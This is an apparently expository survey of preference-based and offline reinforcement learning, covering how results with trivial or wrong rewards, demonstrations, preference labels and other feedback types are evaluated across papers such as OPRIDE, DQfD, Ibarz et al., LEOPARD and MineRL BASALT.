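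Policies trained on human labels also did much better than policies trained on trivial rewards. Six people labelled clips from the larger maze, and Shin and colleagues trained policies on 15 labels from each person. The average return was 117 when the program chose the pairs by disagreement and 120 when it chose them at random. Training on the true reward gave a return of 135, and training on the trivial rewards gave no more than 35.

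Whether a dataset passes the test also depends on the learning algorithm. Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison with three others. The last column applies the formula above to all four:

| Algorithm, HalfCheetah-medium-replay | True reward | Constant | Zero | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | 4.6% |
| BCQ | 3,400 | 2,659 | 3,185 | 5.8% |
| BEAR | 4,998 | 3,920 | 4,283 | 13.5% |
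| CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 | 72.9% |

CQL performed best when trained on the true reward, and its performance dropped the most without it. To compare a learned reward with a trivial one, an experimenter therefore has to train on both with the same algorithm.

### Why a wrong reward can produce good behaviour

AWR weights each recorded action by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR copies all the recordings equally. Taranovic and colleagues' results for copying every recording therefore provide much the same check as training AWR with a zero reward.

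But copying can't explain why some agents trained on wrong rewards do much better than the policies that made the recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to pessimism. An offline agent can't try out actions, so if it overrates one that nobody recorded, no experience will correct the mistake. Designers therefore make offline algorithms assign low values to actions and situations outside the recordings. As a side effect, the agent has an incentive to stay within what was recorded, now and in the future.

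Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{while staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains, right or wrong. If only good policies can satisfy the constraint, the reward hardly matters.

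This can work even with negated rewards. Suppose Hopper gets −1 for every step it stays up, so that staying up indefinitely gives a total reward of −100. In ordinary training, it learns to fall at once, because a fall stops the penalties. When it learns from a set of recordings, the data contain nothing after a fall, so the algorithm has to estimate the value of what follows. The robot does better to keep hopping if a pessimistic algorithm values this unknown future at −200, but does better to fall if a less pessimistic one values it at −50.

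The guarantee of Li and colleagues has three main conditions:

- The recordings cover the situations and actions of the best policy.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The data have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that stays within the recordings and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

Expert recordings can have such a bias, because an agent that stays within them acts like the expert. The bias can also arise when good recordings last longer than bad ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava. A recording ends early if the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. An agent that copied the recordings failed, but a pessimistic agent reached the key even when trained on a zero, random or negated reward.

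They then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using these three wrong rewards. Most recordings of Hopper and of a two-legged walker stop at a fall, so longer recordings usually have higher returns. On datasets where length and return were strongly linked, two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally learned good policies from all three wrong rewards and sometimes did better than with the true reward. But CQL almost always failed on the walker with wrong rewards. They had removed the steps at which a fall ended the episode, so the agents could not learn from those steps directly.

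Wrong rewards worked less well on varied recordings. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and the walker come from many different policies, so an agent can stay close to the recorded behavior and still act badly. Training on the true reward generally did better on these datasets. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the recorded behavior. The constant reward in Shin and colleagues' experiment therefore probably did well on HalfCheetah because the agent copied the recordings.

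Li and colleagues suggest measuring the bias of a dataset by training on all three wrong rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\, 0)}$$

$J^*$ approximates the best possible return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true return among the three agents. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three agents reaches 80, the estimate is 5. If it reaches 20, the estimate is 1.25. A high estimate means a good score on this dataset is weak evidence of a good reward model. Including the negated reward makes the test stricter than Shin and colleagues' test, because an agent that followed this reward would do the opposite of the task.

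### Ten labels per task

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, present an offline method that needs only ten labels per task. It selects pairs of clips that are likely to affect the choice of policy. OPRL asks about pairs on which its reward networks disagree, but some of these disagreements concern behaviour that no good policy would show. OPRIDE trains two value functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$, which estimate long-run reward, and looks for the pair of clips with the largest

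$$\left| \big(V_1(A) - V_2(A)\big) - \big(V_1(B) - V_2(B)\big) \right|$$

Suppose the two functions assign clip A values of 10 and 4, and clip B values of 3 and 9. The result is |6 − (−6)| = 12. The first function ranks A higher and the second ranks B higher, so a label would show which ranking is correct. If they assign clip B values of 8 and 2 instead, the result is 0, because both rank A above B by the same margin, even though their values for each clip still differ.

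OPRIDE also guards against errors in the learned reward. It lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most, so uncertain estimates of later reward have less influence on the policy.

On ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE had an average score of 67.3 with ten labels (the paper prints 65.3, which doesn't match its individual results). OPRL averaged 30.4, and IDRL, the best competitor in the main comparison, averaged 57.0. On six AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and IDRL 52.8.

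Yang and colleagues tested wrong rewards on seven Meta-World tasks:

| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |
| Push wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
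| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |

OPRIDE has the highest score in every row, but its lead is convincing only on some tasks. On Push, it beats the zero reward by 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. Another table in the paper lists 50.9 for OPRIDE on Push with the same ten labels, below the zero reward's score. With 20 labels, OPRIDE's score rises to 76.8, so ten labels may be too few to show a benefit on this task.

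OPRL did worse than the zero reward on six of the seven tasks. A reward learned from too few labels can apparently be worse than none, because it leads the agent away from good behaviour already in the recordings. This reading assumes that all the agents used the same learning algorithm. The paper's main text supports this assumption, but the appendix refers to Li and colleagues' original code for the wrong rewards.

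Yang and colleagues made their Meta-World recordings difficult on purpose. Only 5% come from a competent scripted policy with some noise, and the rest consist mostly of random actions. Every run in Li and colleagues' Meta-World recordings came from a scripted policy, with or without noise.

The paper reports no wrong-reward results for AntMaze or for its D4RL walking and running datasets, where the check matters more. On HalfCheetah-medium, OPRIDE scored 42.4 and the three other methods scored between 41.5 and 42.1. Shin and colleagues found a degradation of only 2.5% on that dataset with AWR, so the reward may hardly matter there. The results tables also don't include an agent trained on the true reward, so they don't show how much hiding it reduced performance.

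### Learning where actions lead before seeing any labels

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use the recordings to learn about the environment before they use any labels. Their method, FB-PbRL, first estimates how often each action will lead to each later situation, with later visits discounted. These estimates, written $M$, turn any reward function into long-run values:

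$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M(s,a,s',a')\, r(s',a')$$

Suppose that after a certain action, a robot will spend a discounted total of 60 steps upright and 40 on the ground. If the reward is 1 for each upright step, the action is worth 60. If the reward is 1 for each step on the ground, it is worth 40. The robot doesn't have to learn again how its body moves when the task changes. (In practice the estimates also depend on the policy the robot follows afterwards, so the method learns a whole family of policies.)

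A table of all pairs of situations would be far too large, so the method describes each situation by a list of numbers. A second list, $z$, describes the task and selects a policy from the family. Training on labels then mainly means finding a suitable $z$. With $b_A$ and $b_B$ as the average descriptions of the situations in two clips, the predicted preference is

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,\, b_A)}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,\, b_A)} + e^{\text{sim}(z,\, b_B)}}$$

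where sim is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction. This is the Bradley-Terry model with similarity to $z$ in place of the reward. The search covers a few hundred numbers at most, far fewer than the parameters of a typical reward network. In a second stage, FB-PbRL also adjusts the descriptions themselves to fit the labels.

The table shows average returns on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. A scripted teacher gave 2,000 labels per task. In the last two columns, both methods could use only 10,000 recorded steps to identify the task, with either the true rewards for those steps or 2,000 comparisons between clips cut from them.

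| Tasks | Best earlier preference method | FB-PbRL | True reward, 10,000 steps | FB-PbRL, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 622 | 386 | 645 |
| Walker | 254 | 763 | 720 | 699 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 847 | 562 | 826 |
| Point mass | 338 | 571 | 399 | 501 |

With the same number of steps, FB-PbRL, which learned from labels, did better than the agents given the true reward in three of the four groups. But those agents used the reward only to calculate $z$, while FB-PbRL also adjusted its descriptions to the task. This extra training may account for the entire advantage. To measure how much hiding the reward hurts performance, the experimenters would have to give the true-reward agents the same second stage of training.

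Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL for their main experiments because of the survival instinct. Their recordings come from an agent that explored in search of novelty, so there is little reason to expect a bias towards any one task, but the main results don't include a run with a trivial reward to confirm this. The closest substitute is a test on two tasks, where the full method did better at every nonzero label weight they tried than with the weight set to zero.

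Training on a trivial reward would also help interpret the results of the weaker methods. On the walker tasks, the five earlier preference methods had average returns between 232 and 254, although they learn from labels in very different ways. If training on a zero reward also gave an average return of about 240, none of the five would have learned anything useful from its 2,000 labels.

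## Demonstrations, with and without the true reward

Demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert, are a natural alternative to preference labels because an agent can also learn a task from them without any reward from the environment. An agent can learn from demonstrations alone, or combine them with preference labels or the true reward. Comparing these agents shows how much each source contributes.

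### Copying an expert

The simplest kind of imitation learning trains a network to predict the expert's action from each observation in a demonstration. It needs no reward and no practice in the environment.

However, mistakes accumulate. An agent that picks the expert's action 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. A single mistake can put it in a situation the expert avoided, and the recordings don't show how to get out. With an algorithm called DAgger, the expert specifies what to do in the situations the learner reaches, but has to be available throughout training.

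*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) tested plain copying on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between three and twelve times, and a network learned to predict the person's actions. The network's average score was below the person's best score in all 42 games. In Breakout, it averaged 3.5 points, while the person's worst score was 17. In most games, the network couldn't predict every action even in the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the person may have used information missing from the network's input.

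Imitation is also limited by the expert's skill. In Pong, the person lost by 8 points on average, so even a perfect copy would lose.

### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester and colleagues designed a method, DQfD, that starts by copying and then improves through practice. It builds on deep Q-learning and its estimates of each action's future reward, and works as follows:

1. The demonstrations go into the agent's store of experience and stay there permanently.
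2. Before it plays, the agent trains on the demonstrations alone. It adjusts its estimates to fit the recorded rewards, both one step and ten steps ahead, and learns to give the expert's action the highest estimate. A penalty on large network weights discourages it from memorising the recordings.
3. The agent then plays and adds its own steps to the store. When the store is full, new steps replace the oldest of the agent's own.
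4. It keeps training on a mixture of both kinds of experience. It reuses a step more often if its estimate for that step was far off, and demonstrated steps get an extra bonus.

The copying comes from a "large margin" loss, which applies only to demonstrated steps:

$$J_E = \max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $a_E$ is the expert's action. The margin $l$ is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the agent's estimate is 2.0 for the expert's action and 1.5 and 2.3 for two others. Adding the margin gives 2.0, 2.3 and 3.1, so the loss is 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1. The loss reaches zero once the estimate for the expert's action is at least 0.8 higher than the estimate for every other action.

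Without this loss, training on the recordings can fail badly because the network's estimates for actions the expert never took are arbitrary. Deep Q-learning values a situation by the highest estimate among its actions, so one arbitrary high estimate can inflate the values of all the situations that lead to it.

The margin loss doesn't depend on a reward, so the agent can still copy without one, and a learned reward can replace the true one. Hester and colleagues used the true reward, and DQfD had a higher average score than plain copying in 39 of the 42 games and beat the demonstrator's best score in 14. A similar agent that had the true reward but no demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up with DQfD.

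### Nine games without the reward

Ibarz and colleagues took the recordings for nine of these games, hid the reward and compared four set-ups:

- **Imitation:** the agent only copies the demonstrations.
- **Labels only:** the agent learns from preference labels, starting from random play.
- **Demonstrations and labels:** DQfD runs with a reward learned from labels.
- **Automatic labels added:** a program also pairs each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations, and marks the demonstration as better. This gives 1,000 extra labels that nobody has to judge.

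The set-ups with labels used 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 of them over 50 million steps. An oracle gave the labels in most runs.

When demonstrations are available, the agent trains on them twice before it practises. In the first round, the reward model is still untrained and gives small random rewards, so the agent mainly learns to copy the demonstrations. The teacher then compares clips of this agent's play instead of clips of random play. The reward model trains on these comparisons, and the agent trains on the demonstrations again with the learned reward.

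The table shows average scores with 6,800 labels. The last column includes the automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | Labels only | Demonstrations and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
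| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In the first three, good play requires exploration that a random policy rarely achieves. An agent that starts by copying the demonstrations reaches some of the rewards, so the teacher has something to prefer. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved scores significantly, and using half gave scores similar to those with the full set.

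Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which demonstrations and labels beat imitation. In the abstract they report seven of nine, and in the discussion they add that about 1,000 labels were enough for this. In the results section they report eight, all but Private Eye, and then say that the advantage held in every condition in six. The counts are compatible if they refer to different conditions. Demonstrations and labels would then have beaten imitation in eight games in at least one condition, in seven with the smallest number of labels, and in six in every condition.

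In Private Eye, preference labels made the agent play much worse unless the program added automatic labels. Most of the oracle's labels in this game are ties, so the reward model probably learned little from them, and its rewards then led the agent away from good play it had already copied. The automatic labels at least gave the reward model examples of good play.

Imitation was a weak baseline in these experiments because the agent only copied the expert's recorded behaviour and did not practise in the environment. Ibarz and colleagues did not test imitation methods that include practice, such as rewarding the agent for behaviour that resembles the expert's. The results therefore show that preference labels improve on plain copying, but leave open whether they beat the best use of the same demonstrations.

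### When the expert is in the way

In Enduro, demonstrations lowered the score. The agents beat the expert in every condition, but the margin loss kept favouring the expert's actions. Demonstrations also seem to lower the score when the agent learns from the true reward. In the experiments of Hester and colleagues, the agent scored 1,930 with demonstrations and 2,200 without them.

Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on the expert. Someone without a true reward would find it hard to know whether phasing out the loss would help or hurt on their task.

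The automatic labels can cause a similar problem. They helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but hurt in Breakout. The expert in the Breakout recordings never sends the ball behind the wall, which is the best way to score, so the labels favoured clips of mediocre play.

### A learned reward against the true one

Ibarz and colleagues also list DQfD's scores with the true reward. In the table below, the copying scores come from Hester and colleagues. The last column shows the share of the gap between the copying score and the true-reward score that the learned reward closed. For BeamRider, this is (4,100 − 366)/(5,170 − 366), or 78%.

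| Game | Copying only | Learned reward | True reward | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 78% |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 85 | 310 | 27% |
| Enduro | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 59% |
| Hero | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 | 29% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 | 60% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 19 | 11 | 125% |
| Private Eye | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 | no gap |
| Q\*bert | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 53% |
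| Seaquest | 196 | 500 | 12,400 | 2% |

The agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one in Pong and Private Eye. In Private Eye, even the true reward didn't help the agent improve on copying the demonstrations. In Pong, the expert's poor play may have lowered the true-reward agent's score, since a similar agent without demonstrations scored 17.

The learned reward closed about half the gap or more in BeamRider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. It closed less than a third of the gap in Hero and Breakout, and almost none of it in Seaquest. Even so, the Hero agent scored six times as much as plain copying did.

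The two columns of rewards come from different experiments. The true-reward scores match those that Hester and colleagues published, apart from rounding, so Ibarz and colleagues seem to have taken them from that paper. Hester and colleagues report scores from the best stretch of 3 million steps, while the learned-reward scores are from the end of training. Hester and colleagues' agents also received a signal when a game ended, which matters a lot in Seaquest, and they trained on the demonstrations for 750,000 updates before playing, instead of 80,000. Some of these differences probably make the learned reward look worse than it is.

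### What would be a fair rival

Ibarz and colleagues say that the methods in their table are not directly comparable. They suggest that a fairer comparison would use an agent that receives the true reward on only as many steps as the labels covered, at most 340,000 of 50 million. They expected this agent to do very poorly but did not report testing it.

This rival would still get far more information than the preference learner. Each label compares two 25-step clips, so the teacher gives one answer for every 50 steps, while the rival would get 50 reward values. The two would get the same amount of information only if the rival received the reward on far fewer steps.

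Its performance would also depend on how it handled the other 99%. If it treated every hidden reward as zero, it would miss almost everything it earned. But it could train a reward model on the 340,000 rewards it had seen and use the model's predictions everywhere else, as the preference learner does. I expect this version would do much better, at least in games where rewards are common.

Each comparison answers a different question:

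| The agent with demonstrations and labels against | Question |
|---|---|
| The same demonstrations and the true reward on every step | How much does replacing the reward with labels cost? |
| The same demonstrations and the true reward on under 1% of steps | Do comparisons make better use of those steps than rewards would? |
| The same demonstrations and nothing else | What do the labels add? |
| The same labels without demonstrations | What do the demonstrations add? |
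| Another agent that took the same hours of human work | How should a person spend their time? |

Someone without a reward function can't use the true reward at any step, so the last three questions matter most to them.

### Counting human hours

At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 6,800 labels take about nine hours and 1,133 labels take an hour and a half. The demonstrations, played at 15 steps a second, take much less time. The five games of Hero last about 37 minutes in total, enough time for a person to give about 460 labels. The recordings for the other games last between 12 minutes (Breakout and Private Eye) and 84 minutes (Q\*bert).

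In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest number of labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. It also took less human time, about three hours compared with nine. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. But in Enduro, the 47 minutes of demonstrated play made the agent worse.

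This accounting leaves out the time it takes to become an expert. A professional game tester recorded the demonstrations, while contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning gave the human labels. If nobody can perform a task, such as controlling every joint of a simulated walker, demonstrations are effectively impossible to get. A less obvious drawback of labels is that the teacher has to keep answering while the agent trains, whereas an expert can record all the demonstrations in one session.

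### Ranking the demonstrations

An agent can become more skilled than the expert it learns from if someone can tell which demonstrations are better. T-REX, a method from 2019, starts with ranked demonstrations of varying quality. It cuts them into clips and trains a reward model to give higher scores to clips from higher-ranked demonstrations. An agent then trains with the learned reward.

Suppose three recordings show a walker covering 10, 20 and 30 metres. An agent that copies the best one will cover 30 metres at most. If a reward model has learned from a ranking of the recordings that moving forward is good, it will also reward an agent for covering 50 metres.

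Ranking demonstrations takes little human effort. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 ordered pairs, and cutting them into clips gives thousands of comparisons, but these all come from a single ranking, which contains at most 29 bits of information. Some of the clip comparisons will also be wrong, since the best demonstration may include a stumble and the worst may include a few good steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extension called D-REX, which needs no human ranking because it creates one artificially by perturbing the demonstrations.

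T-REX compares demonstrations only with each other. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that this ignores how much better they may be than other behaviour. Their own method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does and trains one reward model on this ranking and on ordinary preference labels. For each item in the ranking, the reward model should make the following probability high:

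$$P = \frac{e^{R(\text{item})}}{e^{R(\text{item})} + \sum_{\text{items ranked below}} e^{R}}$$

With only one item ranked below, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If a demonstration scores 3 and two of the agent's runs score 2 and 1, the exponentials of the scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability that the demonstration ranks first is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 67%. Training raises this probability by widening the gap between the demonstration's score and the scores of the runs.

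LEOPARD also ranks the demonstrations above the agent's future behaviour. If the agent outperforms the expert, this part of the ranking is wrong, and the learned reward may hold the agent back, as the demonstrations did in Enduro.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each. A program gave noisy labels, and agents trained on the true reward provided the demonstrations. The table also includes a more common procedure, which learns a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then adjusts it with labels. For this procedure, the table shows the best result from four training settings.

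| Method | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, labels only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| The same, half the demonstrations, then labels | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

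In Cliff Walking, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, and 100 points each time it falls off a cliff. An episode lasts 250 steps, so the label-trained agent's return of −252 means it learned to avoid the cliff but almost never reached the goal. Demonstrations solved this problem, although Brown and colleagues removed as outliers three of the 16 runs with demonstrations alone and two of the 16 with the mixture.

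The mixture did better than labels alone on all four tasks, but the difference was clear only in Cliff Walking, and it did not clearly beat demonstrations alone on any task. The order of training seems to matter more. Under the usual procedure, adding labels after the demonstrations did worse than demonstrations alone on every task, and much worse on three. Halving the number of demonstrations may explain part of this, but Brown and colleagues also warn that a reward model can forget what it learned from demonstrations if it then trains only on labels. LEOPARD trains on both throughout, and Ibarz and colleagues likewise kept the demonstrations in the agent's store.

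### Comparing kinds of feedback

Brown and colleagues chose the amount of each kind of feedback so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with it alone. This is suitable for testing mixtures, but it can't show which kind is more useful for the same effort. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, gave each kind the same number of items instead. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 items of each:

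| Feedback | What the simulated teacher provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a given clip |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then an agent on each reward model. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a simulated swimmer has to move forward. In some environments, including Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse with any learned reward than with the true one.

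The success of descriptions is also relevant to the rival that Ibarz and colleagues proposed. A description gives the reward model the average true reward over a small group of steps, so the agent learns from a limited sample of rewards and relies on predictions for the rest. This worked well, which suggests that an agent with the reward on 1% of its steps need not do poorly if it trains a reward model. The evidence is indirect, because most of these tasks have dense rewards and the clips came from agents that had trained on the true reward.

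The same number of items can take different amounts of effort to collect. People would find it hard to give an average reward for a group of situations, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions is a challenge. Demonstrations and comparisons may take more similar amounts of time than it seems. Recording 10,000 clips of 50 steps at the Atari rate of 15 steps a second would take about nine hours, while making 10,000 comparisons would take about 13. However, no person could control these simulated bodies at that rate.

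Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model can be useful without resembling the true reward. The rewards learned from demonstrations correlated only weakly with the true reward, but agents trained on them in Humanoid, a simulated human body, came close to the expert's performance. One likely reason is that the reward model learned to distinguish expert clips from random ones, and the agent needs only a reward that leads it towards expert behaviour.

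Averaging the predictions of all six reward models brought no reliable gain. The combination did as well as the best single model in HalfCheetah, but no better than a typical single model in Walker2d.

Which kind of feedback is most informative also depends on the amount. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many reward functions remain possible after different kinds of feedback from an error-free teacher. In a small grid world, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions when there were five items of each kind of feedback. Comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited, and they prove that this holds in general for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

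Suppose three routes from the same starting point are worth 10, 5 and 0. One demonstration of the best route shows that it beats the other two, which would take two comparisons to establish. Further demonstrations from that point only repeat this, but one more comparison shows that the middle route beats the worst. The agent needs to know which of those two is better if it later works in a building where the best route is blocked.

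The proof assumes that the teacher can compare any two behaviours, but this advantage can be lost when the pairs are chosen at random. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen comparisons were less informative than emergency stops, in which the teacher halts the agent. The teacher mostly stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

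These results suggest starting with a few demonstrations and then using comparisons to settle what they leave open. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, developed a method that does this for robot arms. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. They are careful to keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to another person. The method sorts the features of the task into three groups and treats each differently:

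- For features that the demonstrations show consistently, such as the distance to the laptop, it keeps the estimated weight.
- For relevant features that they show inconsistently, such as the distance to the person, it discards the estimate and starts with no opinion.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes a weight near zero.

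The robot then chooses the pairs of movements whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty. These pairs differ mainly in the neglected features, and the robot tells the person to focus on those features when answering.

The usual approach takes its starting estimates for all features from the demonstrations, so it uses some of its early questions to correct errors in those estimates. In simulation, the new method did up to 30.8% better than this approach with few questions. In a study with human participants, the better starting estimates and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The method depends on a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about anything that came from neither the designer nor the demonstrations.

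## Tasks that have no true reward to check against

When a task has no true reward, researchers need another way to tell whether the agent learned what its teacher wanted. They have watched videos, written a measure after training, held contests between agents and counted successful attempts.

### Backflips, one-legged running and level driving

Christiano and colleagues taught three behaviours for which they had no reward function, with the same settings as in their benchmark experiments:

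| Behaviour | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Consistently flips, lands upright and repeats |
| HalfCheetah moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
| Enduro car keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of an episode, but changes of background confuse it |

The researchers gave all of these labels themselves. As evidence they published videos, without success rates.

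The videos are useful evidence that the agents learned these behaviours from the labels. Enduro awards points for overtaking, so an agent that had learned to pursue the game's score would have passed the other cars. This agent drove level with them instead, which it almost certainly learned from the labels. A robot is also unlikely to repeat backflips and land upright each time by accident. But the videos don't show how often the agents fail, or how they compare with an agent trained on a suitable reward.

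Some tasks have no reward function only because nobody has yet made the effort to write one. The backflip may be one of them, since Cheng and colleagues later checked their students' backflip labels against a formula written by experts.

### New behaviours from old recordings

Shin and colleagues taught agents new behaviours from fixed recordings. In one task, the recordings showed a ball rolling between random points in an open maze. One researcher compared clips and preferred those with counter-clockwise movement. The agent learned to circle the maze indefinitely, although no recording contained a complete orbit. This was possible because the learned reward applies to short stretches of movement. Some recordings show the ball moving right along the bottom, others show it moving up the right-hand side, and the policy can join these stretches.

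Shin and colleagues also taught the agent to circle clockwise, to stay near the top, and to trace a 2 and a Z. They say who labelled the clips only for the counter-clockwise orbit. The six people who labelled clips of the larger maze also labelled clips for this orbit, and all six taught it successfully, so success on this task doesn't depend on a labeller who knows how the method works.

For a cart that balances a pole, they wrote a measure with which to score the finished policies. The 1,000 recordings came from random control and lasted 200 steps each. The table gives the average number of steps on which the cart showed each behaviour:

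| Behaviour | In the recordings | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced | 23 | 111 |
| Pole swinging clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Pole swinging counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

A step counts as balanced if the pole is within 24 degrees of upright and the cart is on the visible part of the track. The paper doesn't state who or what labelled these clips.

The labeller was supposed to prefer a pole that swings as fast as possible, but the measure counts only the direction, so a slow swing scores as well as a fast one. Still, the measure shows a weakness in the clockwise agent that a video might not. The two swinging tasks are mirror images, and the recordings contain about as much of one as of the other, so the clockwise agent should have been able to do about as well as the other agent, but it fell 62 steps short of that agent's 190.

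The balancing agent has no such second agent to compare it with. Its 111 steps are clearly an improvement over random control, but that is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the 200 steps an agent could have balanced after learning from these recordings. Shin and colleagues could have found out by training a second agent with their measure as the reward.

### Minecraft tasks defined in words

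*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed a contest on four tasks in the video game Minecraft, each defined by a short description in English. The organisers ran it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Look for a cave without digging down, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
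| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode with a scenic view of it | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| Build a house | Add a house in the style of the village, then give a brief tour | 12 minutes |

Competitors could use any method, and the organisers gave them recordings of people doing each task. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these tasks with the Atari games that an agent can play well out of curiosity alone. Without some information from people, an agent in Minecraft can't discover that it should build a scenic waterfall.

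To compare two agents, the organisers ran both from the same starting world and showed the videos to a person, who picked the better one or called a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turned the results into a rating for each agent. The organisers then rescaled the ratings for each task:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{mean rating}}{\max(\text{standard deviation},\, 1)}$$

An average agent scores 0. The lower limit on the denominator keeps tiny differences from looking large when all the agents behave alike.

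#### 2021: a reward model that didn't help

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams used human feedback during training. The winning team, KAIROS, scored 0.67 with hand-written rules, an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures, and a navigation policy that copied the demonstrations. The second team, obsidian, scored 0.61 with imitation learning alone. The organisers' own imitation baseline scored −0.21.

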